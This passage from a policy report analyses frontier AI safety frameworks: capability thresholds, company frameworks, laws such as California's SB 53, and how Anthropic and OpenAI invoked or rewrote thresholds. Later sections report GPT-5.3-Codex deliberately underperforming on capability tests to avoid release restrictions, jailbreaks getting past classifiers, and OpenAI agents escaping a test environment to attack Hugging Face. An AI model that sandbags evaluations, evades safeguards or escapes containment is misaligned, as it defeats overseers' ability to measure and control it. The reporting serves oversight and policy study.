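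| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits significant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a stated goal |
| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a capable mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research |
| What OpenAI must do | Secure the model and have adequate safeguards before release | Have safeguards during development too, and halt until it has specified them |

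Suppose OpenAI wants to release a new model that may have reached the High level in biology. Staff first run automated tests on a version that rarely refuses dangerous questions, because refusals would hide what the model can do. The tests cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from the idea to the weapon's release. OpenAI decides beforehand which scores suggest that a model may have reached the High level.

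The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for more evidence, such as a laboratory study. It makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, so a high score alone does not determine its conclusion.

If the group finds the model is at the High level, staff write a second report on safeguards. They might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor its users, or limit access to trusted customers. They must also protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can remove the refusals. The group recommends release if it is confident that these measures "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides, and may do so without the group. A board committee can review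 the decision, and the board can reverse it.

This trigger is discretionary because, as with the catastrophe annex in Katrina, the strict instructions apply only once someone recognises the condition. OpenAI improves on the annex by requiring tests before every major release, which prompt a check for the condition even if nobody thinks to raise it. These tests help less at the Critical level, where the danger begins before release. During development, OpenAI tests a model under the framework only if OpenAI's forecasts justify it, and OpenAI chooses which checkpoint to test.

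The 2025 framework also did not specify which safeguards would be adequate at the Critical level. If a model reached that level, OpenAI would halt development until it had specified them. It expected to update the framework before then. By August 2026 it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, and in September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

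### From one framework to twelve

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. The AI company Anthropic published the first framework that September, with levels loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. OpenAI issued a first version of its framework in December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. DeepMind's first version listed thresholds and protections but did not match them to each other, as Holden Karnofsky noted in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. The company would instead choose the protections case by case.

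At an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write frameworks, and four more joined later. They agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without further protection, and to explain how they chose them. In the extreme, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

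METR counted twelve published frameworks in its December 2025 comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They came from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025, revised 2026) names six companies that had made the Seoul promise but had not published a framework, including Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China. Two other leading Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had neither made the promise nor published a framework.

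METR found that all twelve companies' policies described safeguards for released models and a way to revise the policy. Only nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. The three without capability thresholds, Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA, promised precautions but did not tie them to a level of dangerous ability.

### Karnofsky's argument

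Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of if-then commitments and privately encouraged companies to adopt it, so he writes as an advocate. His main example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. He imagines an attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The model reaches the threshold if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 per cent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon.

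A developer whose model crosses that threshold may release it only in a form that reliably prevents a determined attacker from getting such advice. It may store the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. If it cannot meet these conditions, it should not release or keep the model.

The reasoning behind the commitment has five steps:

1. AI models may acquire catastrophic abilities in the coming years, and nobody can predict when.
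2. Protections against misuse and theft take a long time to build, so a company that waits for the ability to appear will be too late.
3. The protections are costly, so developers should not have to apply them to models that lack the ability.
4. Tests can show in time whether a model is getting close.
5. People who disagree about when the ability will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does.

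Karnofsky concludes that companies should make if-then commitments voluntarily and learn from using them, and that governments should later turn the workable ones into law.

Some evidence supports the second step. Anthropic reported that its security and safety teams had to hire rapidly to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its next level. A believable commitment can therefore prompt a company to prepare before any model reaches the threshold.

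The argument's most distinctive claim is that people can support the same commitment without first agreeing on when, or whether, dangerous models will arrive. Someone who expects them next year can support it because it will soon require protections, while someone who expects them never to arrive can support it because the company will pay for little more than testing.

But agreement may be easy because one side thinks the commitment is unlikely to be triggered. Suppose two directors vote on a commitment to delay a product, at a cost of $1 billion, if the model turns out to be dangerous. One thinks the chance of that is 80 per cent and the other thinks it is 5 per cent, so they expect the commitment to cost $800 million and $50 million respectively. Both vote yes. If the model does turn out to be dangerous, the delay will cost twenty times what the second director expected, and he will have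 a strong reason to look for a reading of the commitment that lets the company go ahead. His vote is reliable only if he asked himself beforehand whether the delay would be worth $1 billion once the danger was real.

The two directors must also agree on how dangerous the ability would be. Karnofsky acknowledges that tight controls on materials and services such as DNA synthesis could make these weapons infeasible even with expert advice. A director who thinks existing controls are already tight enough has reason to reject the commitment, no matter when he expects the ability to arrive. If-then commitments can get around disputes about timing, but not about how much harm an ability would do.

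### What a test can settle

The fourth step, that tests can show when a model is close, is the weakest. An ideal test would give novices basic equipment and the AI model, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had only textbooks and search engines. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky describes substitutes. Researchers can set similar laboratory tasks with a harmless organism. They can also have a human expert play the AI in a chat with novices and turn the conversations into test questions. When he wrote, the most common and cheapest method was to ask the model questions about biology or chemistry.

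Answering these question sets is much easier than advising someone through a whole weapons project, so a model that does badly on them is probably far below the threshold. A model that does well may still be below it, because it might have memorised similar questions, or it might know the theory but be unable to help when an experiment goes wrong. Simple tests like these can therefore clear weak models, but they become less informative as models approach the threshold, when the company most needs to know whether they have reached it.

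A low score can also understate a model's abilities, because a model that fails a test may pass with different instructions, further training or better tools. OpenAI therefore treats any single result as a lower bound on what a model can do. Karnofsky accepts that testers will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous ability completely. He proposes a buffer, so that the company acts when tests suggest the ability is near. Like the river town's lower threshold, a buffer allows more time to respond but causes more false activations, and someone still has to decide how wide it should be.

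More precise thresholds can trigger late. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or about four weeks by OpenAI's estimate, and to keep up that pace for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI would have built about three new generations before the model met the condition. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with an earlier one, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which is harder to measure.

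### Companies as their own judges

A company that finds its model dangerous may lose months of sales, and the people who judge whether the model is dangerous usually work for the company. At OpenAI, the leadership appoints the advisory group and can reappoint its members after their one-year terms. OpenAI brings in outside testers when it thinks a release warrants them and they are available.

Other companies offer little more independence. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve frameworks did not mention internal audit. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Anthropic committed to an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures, not whether its judgements were right.

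Karnofsky accepts this objection and treats companies judging themselves as a temporary stage. He expects the commitments to need outside auditors and regulation, and thinks the rules should eventually be stricter than companies would choose for themselves. But an auditor would add little without both expertise and independence, and few people have that expertise because the field is so young.

### Rivals who do not follow

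If one company delays a dangerous model and a competitor releases a similar one without safeguards, the careful company loses customers and the public may be no safer. Karnofsky therefore suggests that early commitments can include an escape clause, which lets a company stop following them if a developer without such commitments is close to overtaking it.

OpenAI's version is narrower. If OpenAI can confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements, provided that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI announces it, and OpenAI's safeguards stay stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic included a similar clause in its May 2025 framework and promised to press the US government for regulation if it used the clause. Meta built the comparison into its threshold, which a model reaches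 only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack.

These clauses make sense for weapons advice, because an attacker needs only one source of it. They make less sense for models that might act against their developers' wishes, because each additional model adds a separate danger. The clauses also tie a careful company's standards to those of a careless one. Companies are most likely to be able to use the clauses when several of them are close to the same dangerous ability, which is also when the commitment is supposed to restrain them.

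### Scoring the twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, assessed what the twelve frameworks commit companies to do. They drew up 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each company from 0 to 100 per cent on each. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

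Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8 per cent. Stelling and colleagues also combined the best scores any company had achieved on each criterion to see what was already achievable.

| Area | Median company | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Protective measures | 21% | 54% |
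| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The 54 per cent, triple a typical company's score, may overstate what a company could achieve by copying its peers, because the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria came from a company outside the five leading developers. Stelling and colleagues point out that such companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. Copying would help least with analysing risks and setting thresholds, where even the combined best practices reach only 39 per cent.

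The low scores also warrant caution. The criteria come from industries with decades of accidents to learn from, and a company gets credit for a written promise even if the promise is badly designed or the company breaks it. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the report on test results it had promised. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

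Stelling and colleagues' finding about vagueness does not depend on their scoring scale, because anyone can check the companies' wording. Most companies set thresholds with terms such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help counts as meaningful. None gave a substantial numerical standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get round a model's refusals. xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut down a system in some circumstances, which commits it to nothing because it could shut the system down or leave it running without breaking its word. Stelling and colleagues conclude that such language makes it difficult to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it did what it promised.

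They accept that flexibility may suit a document that helps a company learn, since nobody yet knows which safeguards work. But flexibility works poorly in a document that outsiders use to hold the company to account, and legislators have begun to use frameworks that way.

### What the laws add

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, their thresholds for catastrophic risk. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but the company still chooses the threshold and the response.

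A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company covered by the main duties, that maximum is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Companies may even benefit under the law from writing vague commitments, because the state can enforce very little against a company that promises only to consider a pause.

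SB 53 defines catastrophe to include death or serious injury to 50 or more people, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's 2025 definition of severe harm starts at thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars, so OpenAI's own thresholds could miss disasters that California wants companies to plan for. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect.

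New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists New York, California and Illinois as states that have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A company that dislikes California's rules will therefore face rules on similar subjects in other large states.

The European Union asks for more detail. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and they can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office and define levels of risk in terms of what models can do. According to the text in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, these levels must be measurable, which addresses the vagueness that Stelling and colleagues found. At least one must also be a level that the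 company's models have not yet reached, so a company whose models pass its highest level has to define another.

California has also started to address the problem of companies judging themselves. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes two laws from September 2026, which create a state register of AI auditors and a system for independently auditing whether AI models comply with state law. One of their sponsors, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said the state could not expect industry "to simply grade its own homework". Such auditors could check whether a company had run the tests and written the reports described in its framework. They would find it much harder to judge whether a model had crossed a threshold of "meaningful" help, because the company would not have defined the word.

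## AI safety thresholds that have been invoked

Anthropic and OpenAI have both activated safeguards under loosely worded thresholds of this kind. Anthropic did so when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did so for ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. In each case, the company acted because its model might have crossed the threshold, without having established that it had.

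### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy groups precautions into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Before Opus 4, every Anthropic model ran under ASL-2, which meant training it to refuse dangerous requests and guarding its weights against opportunistic thieves. The policy required stricter ASL-3 protections once a model could "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained that these protections were also required if it had not yet determined that a model was sufficiently far below that threshold.

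This rule is close to a default-to-act trigger, because unfinished tests are a reason to add protections rather than wait. Staff still have to decide how far below the threshold counts as "sufficiently far".

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company applied its threshold for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic had judged an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below the threshold not to need ASL-3 protections, but had seen some improvement on tests that stand in for steps in making a biological weapon. It therefore decided to prepare the protections for its next most advanced model, whether or not that model would need them. That model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some of the outside experts who tested it reported that its performance was different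 in kind from that of any earlier model they had tested. Anthropic activated ASL-3 before finishing its evaluation and reserved the right to return to ASL-2. It judged that Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, had improved less and was not approaching the threshold.

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check each request and answer, and block any that could help with a weapon. At first they covered only biological weapons. They were not meant to hide single facts, such as the formula for sarin, because Anthropic's advisers thought an attacker would mostly need help over a long process with many chances to fail. Anthropic worried more about universal jailbreaks, phrasings that reliably get past a model's defences. It offered rewards to outside testers who found one, and ran slower, more accurate monitors on past conversations.

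Anthropic also put in place more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. For example, two people have to authorise access to them, and the company limits how fast data can leave its secure systems, which gives the security team more time to notice a theft. If the weights filled 2 terabytes, copying them out would take 33 minutes at a gigabyte a second, but more than two days at 10 megabytes a second.

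Anthropic did not have to give up the release, but it accepted that the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate questions and would require extra computing, which it described as "moderate". Starting work on the classifiers early probably mattered as much as the wording of the rule, since a company without working classifiers would have had to delay the model to comply.

### ChatGPT agent and the High level in biology

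ChatGPT agent can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI announced in the *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it would treat the system as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the system could help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI trained the system to refuse dangerous requests, ran classifiers and monitors on all its conversations, and set up a process to act against users who misused it.

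Test scores alone do not explain why OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High. An outside analysis, *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, found that the system performed much like OpenAI's earlier model o3 on the company's tests for dangerous abilities, and OpenAI had not treated o3 as High. The agent's tools may have made the same knowledge more useful to an attacker. OpenAI may also have become more cautious about scores it had accepted before, or more willing to activate safeguards once it had built them.

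The same analysis points out that this was the first time OpenAI had based its claim that a system was safe on safeguards, not just on the system's lack of dangerous abilities. From then on, a flaw in the safeguards could matter a great deal. *Risky Business*, a commentary from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for choosing the High level without definitive evidence and recommended the approach to other developers.

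OpenAI used almost the same wording for GPT-5, and by February 2026 it was routinely treating its recent models as High in biology. The evidence was still mixed. OpenAI's models scored below the median PhD scientist's 42 per cent on a test of repairing faulty laboratory protocols, but above the median expert's 22.1 per cent on a test about virus experiments that had gone wrong. The first result could support an argument that the models were below the threshold, but OpenAI did not have to settle that question before each release.

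### GPT-5.3-Codex and the High level in cybersecurity

OpenAI explained its reasoning about cybersecurity much more fully. It studied past attacks that caused severe harm and found that each required skill at discovering serious flaws, running an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. It chose one test for each skill. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a model must pass all three to count as High, but passing does not prove that it is High, because the tests are easier than attacking a well-defended company. The simulated networks, for instance, have no defenders watching for intruders.

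GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, was the first to pass all three. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency. OpenAI also published results from Irregular, an outside security laboratory.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: exploiting flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| OpenAI: attack scenarios in simulated networks | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
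| Irregular: simulated network attacks | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular: avoiding detection | 52% | 53% |

The two models did equally well on OpenAI's third test, a set of professional hacking puzzles. The later model improved most clearly on the simulated networks, where a model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. On the web test, which OpenAI used to measure consistency, the models differed by about three attempts in 102. If that test decided the earlier model's classification, a very small difference separated a model that needed the safeguards from one that did not.

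Irregular's results would have given OpenAI some grounds for not activating the safeguards, but OpenAI activated them anyway. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in Irregular's most realistic set. GPT-5.2 Thinking, an earlier model that OpenAI had not classed as High, beat it on network attacks and on exploiting flaws, although Irregular seems to have run the models with different software. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described GPT-5.3-Codex as "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", a firmer claim than the one in the system card.

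OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests and added a monitor that sorts conversations by risk. Customers who often use the model for risky but legitimate work, such as testing a client's defences, must verify their identity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page for developers says the company redirects suspicious traffic to a less capable model and expects this to affect "a very small portion" of use.

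On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitor caught 88.8 per cent of the answers it should have flagged, but only 24.1 per cent of its flags were correct. Outside testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks and found six that worked completely. The UK's AI Security Institute found another in about ten hours. It got forbidden answers to 78 per cent of the test requests when testers could try each one up to 200 times. OpenAI concluded that the remaining risk was low enough, because most attackers would struggle to find such a jailbreak and those who did could still lose their accounts. Activating the safeguards therefore did not settle whether they were strong enough, which was also left to OpenAI to judge.

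### Acting on doubt

It is easier for a company to conclude that it "cannot rule out" an ability than that the model has it. Suppose OpenAI's advisers think there is a 30 per cent chance that a model has crossed a threshold. They will probably not conclude that it has, but if they only have to decide whether they can rule it out, they will say they cannot, and the safeguards will go ahead.

Under the cost-loss rule, waiting for proof that a model has crossed a threshold before adding safeguards would be a mistake if the safeguards are a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent. This is especially true because Anthropic found that models near a threshold take longer to evaluate.

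The wording also makes activation easier for the people who decide, because they do not have to announce that their product can help terrorists. If the model is later found to be harmless, that does not show they were wrong, and they can withdraw the safeguards without admitting a false activation. In all three cases, the company could also release the model on the same day, so activation was much more like a shift manager declaring an emergency while the reactor keeps running than like a pilot giving up a landing.

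If tests can never completely rule out an ability, as Karnofsky accepts, a company has to decide how much doubt is enough to invoke a threshold. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave a probability. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards but was confident enough that Sonnet 4 did not. It cited "substantially greater" capabilities in Opus 4 and "more modest" improvements in Sonnet 4, but an outsider could not use these descriptions to classify a model halfway between them.

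OpenAI's cyber tests come closest to an answer, because a model that fails any of the three is rated below High. Others could therefore check the company's reason for not rating a model High, provided that it fixes the tests and passing marks beforehand. However, OpenAI has added simulated attacks or replaced puzzles in several releases since April 2025, and it repaired one scenario after testing of GPT-5.2-Codex revealed a flaw. These changes may have improved the tests, but they also make it harder to compare one decision with the next.

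Models may also do badly on tests on purpose, which would make a low score weaker evidence that they lack an ability. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes gave deliberately poor answers to questions about its abilities in fields such as biology or chemistry. In some cases its written reasoning mentioned avoiding restrictions on its release. Refusals can also hide an ability, so OpenAI counts them as correct answers when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.

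Google DeepMind uses a buffer like the one Karnofsky proposes. It sets "alert thresholds" below its capability thresholds, and reported in August 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached one for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The standard of evidence for declining to invoke a threshold matters more at higher levels, where precautions are more burdensome. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Opus 4, it also determined that the model did not need ASL-4, whose protections it had not yet defined. In September 2026 it found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel ones. A company that strongly wants to avoid the higher level could keep calling the evidence for it inconclusive. OpenAI instead announced in August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical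 cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out the Critical level in its forthcoming model Astra.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The High level in cybersecurity was also supposed to trigger safeguards inside OpenAI. A model that is good at breaking into computers might use that skill against its developers' wishes, for example to copy itself out of the company or sabotage research. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against this and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. Because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, the group argued that OpenAI had broken the law.

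OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber ability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had added this reading to the system card it published with the model, where it acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that autonomy did not matter. It promised to clarify the wording in a future version.

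An interpretation written before the dispute mostly supports the watchdog. In April 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent analyst, reviewed the new framework in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He listed safeguards against misbehaving models as one consequence of High cyber ability when a model is used at large scale inside the company, and he did not mention autonomy as a condition. But he added the word "probably", so a careful reader with no stake in GPT-5.3-Codex was not certain what the passage meant. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought it was not ambiguous at all.

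The outcome depended on how the framework was interpreted, because OpenAI did not claim to have the full safeguards in place. It had been monitoring its internal use of the model only after the fact, and it accepted that this would be inadequate if the framework required protection against internal risks.

OpenAI's reading also made the condition harder to test. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which introduced the framework, listed long-range autonomy as a research category for further study, not as one of the three abilities with formal thresholds. In the system card, OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test or threshold for autonomy and had relied on substitutes. Its advisory group judged that the model did not have the ability. Yet OpenAI also wrote that the model's attacks on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw it make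 progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours. These observations don't prove that the model could operate alone for long periods, but they make the ability hard to rule out.

OpenAI thus treated doubt differently in the two decisions. It added safeguards against misuse because it could not rule out High cyber ability, but when it could not measure autonomy well either, it took the lack of evidence as a reason not to require more. The difference may have less to do with the evidence than with the fact that only the misuse safeguards were ready. OpenAI could reasonably argue that misuse deserved priority because it was the more immediate danger and the company had seen little sign of misbehaviour by the model, but it could have made that argument by amending the framework before the release. Clarifying the rule on release day looks more like the search for a convenient reading that Schelling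 expects from someone who wants to retreat from a commitment.

The dispute has had no clear outcome. In February, California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July 2026, agents running on newer OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*). The attack is little evidence of what GPT-5.3-Codex could do, but it shows how soon long-range autonomy, the ability OpenAI had made a condition, could appear.

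California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies and ignored signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI told NPR that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The suit relies on unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so even a victory for the state might not settle what the framework required in February.

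### Near misses

Outsiders know about these activations because the companies announced them. They rarely learn how often staff assessed a borderline model and decided it did not meet the threshold.

Anthropic explained why it had kept Sonnet 3.7 below ASL-3. In November 2025, OpenAI described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as very capable in cybersecurity but below High, and predicted that models would cross the threshold "in the near future". Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that the model scored 76 per cent on a set of hacking puzzles, compared with 27 per cent for GPT-5 in August. In December, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach High. It then judged GPT-5.2-Codex to be below the threshold, and later activated the High safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex.

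These disclosures are useful, but they come from companies that activated the next level soon afterwards, when admitting that an earlier model had come close to the threshold made them look careful. A company that kept finding reasons not to activate it would have less to gain from publishing them. Developers also publish system cards mainly for models they release, so there may be no public record of a borderline model used only inside the company.

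It is impossible to calculate how often companies follow their thresholds from public announcements, because these don't show when staff wrongly declined to activate safeguards. A company that activated safeguards for three borderline models would have followed its rule 75 per cent of the time if it wrongly declined for one other model, but only 10 per cent if it wrongly declined for 27, and its announcements would look the same in both cases. Airlines can calculate their rate because flight recorders capture every unstable approach, including those that end in an ordinary landing.

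## AI safety thresholds rewritten as models approached them

OpenAI published its narrower reading of its cybersecurity rule on the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex, when the rule already applied. Companies can also change a trigger before any model reaches it. Suppose the river town's council raises its evacuation threshold from 5.0 to 5.4 metres while the river is at 4.7. The council may have bought faster buses that can clear the streets in three hours, which would make 5.4 the right number. Or it may want to avoid an evacuation that now looks likely. The new rule's wording would be the same in both cases, so judging the change requires knowing when and why the council made it.

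### The promise to define the next level

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, set out the protections for ASL-2 and ASL-3 and left the higher levels for later. Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the promise covered both the capability thresholds and "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model was approaching those thresholds. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Opus 4 in May 2025, it had published broad thresholds for ASL-4 but not the tests.

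Anthropic had withdrawn the promise on 31 March, less than two months earlier. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), keeping the promise would add "unnecessary complexity" because dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. Anthropic would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The explanation has some merit, since a model might become dangerous in biology long before it can automate research. But Anthropic could have promised separate warning tests for each threshold.

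The change was also easy to miss. Anthropic (2026) describes the March revision as "minor updates" on its web page listing past versions, and mentions the new commitment but not the one it replaced. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and denied that the company could change its commitments at any time, saying it has a formal process for doing so.

On 14 May, in the same month as the activation, Anthropic made another change, so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees, from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause this. However, a thief who published the weights would also give many people an unguarded model.

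### What replaced the pledge to pause

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the central promise of the original policy was that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
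|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must hold back a model | Whenever it lacks adequate safeguards | In two situations that depend on its competitors |
| Safeguards at the highest levels | Required of Anthropic, whatever others do | Recommended to the whole industry; Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| Anthropic's own plans | Requirements for training and release | Some continuing protections, plus public goals that are "not hard commitments" |
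| Reporting | Reports on abilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

The remaining commitments to delay apply only to a "highly capable" model, which in February meant one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Anthropic listed three scenarios:

1. **Anthropic is ahead.** It has or will soon have such a model, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one. It will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
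2. **Its competitors are careful.** It has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good overall.
3. **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

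If Anthropic has one close competitor with poor safeguards, none of these commitments requires a delay. Under the old policy, Anthropic added protections to Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Under the new rule, Anthropic does not have to delay if it is unsure what its competitors have, and it expects to lack the necessary information "in many cases". In April it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances. Anthropic accurately called this a clarification, since a company is always free to pause.

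Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite and gave three reasons for it. First, tests had not settled whether models were dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, but a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available by the time such studies end. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, no company could meet some of the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, an American research institute, judged that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

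Anthropic could have kept the pledge by defining the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but it rejected that as contrary to the policy's spirit. Its candour deserves credit. But the third reason alone cannot justify dropping the pledge, because the pledge was written for the case in which Anthropic could not provide the safeguards. Its argument about rivals matters more. Anthropic wrote that if one company pauses and the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may be less safe.

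That problem was foreseeable in 2023. Anthropic says it hoped governments would be coordinating safeguards by the time models reached the higher levels. It therefore learned largely about politics and competition, and had not found the models to be less dangerous than it had feared.

The rewrite also came as Anthropic's models were nearing another threshold. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate entry-level AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Version 3.0 has no threshold for entry-level research. But Anthropic probably gained little from removing it. Crossing it would have required a written case about the risk of the model pursuing its own goals, and Anthropic published a report on that risk for Opus 4.6 anyway.

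### New definitions in 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In May it reworded its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons:

| | February | May |
|---|---|---|
| Help from the model | "Significantly" helps attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with experts | Can "functionally substitute" for one of a small number of world-leading specialists |
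| Scale of the weapon | Far worse than COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

A model now has to provide more help to reach the threshold, but the weapon can be less destructive. Anthropic said the new wording better matched the threat it was worried about. When it judged in September that Claude Opus 5.5 was below this threshold, outsiders could not tell whether the model would also have been below the February threshold. Anthropic could settle such questions by reporting its judgement under both wordings for one or two models after each change.

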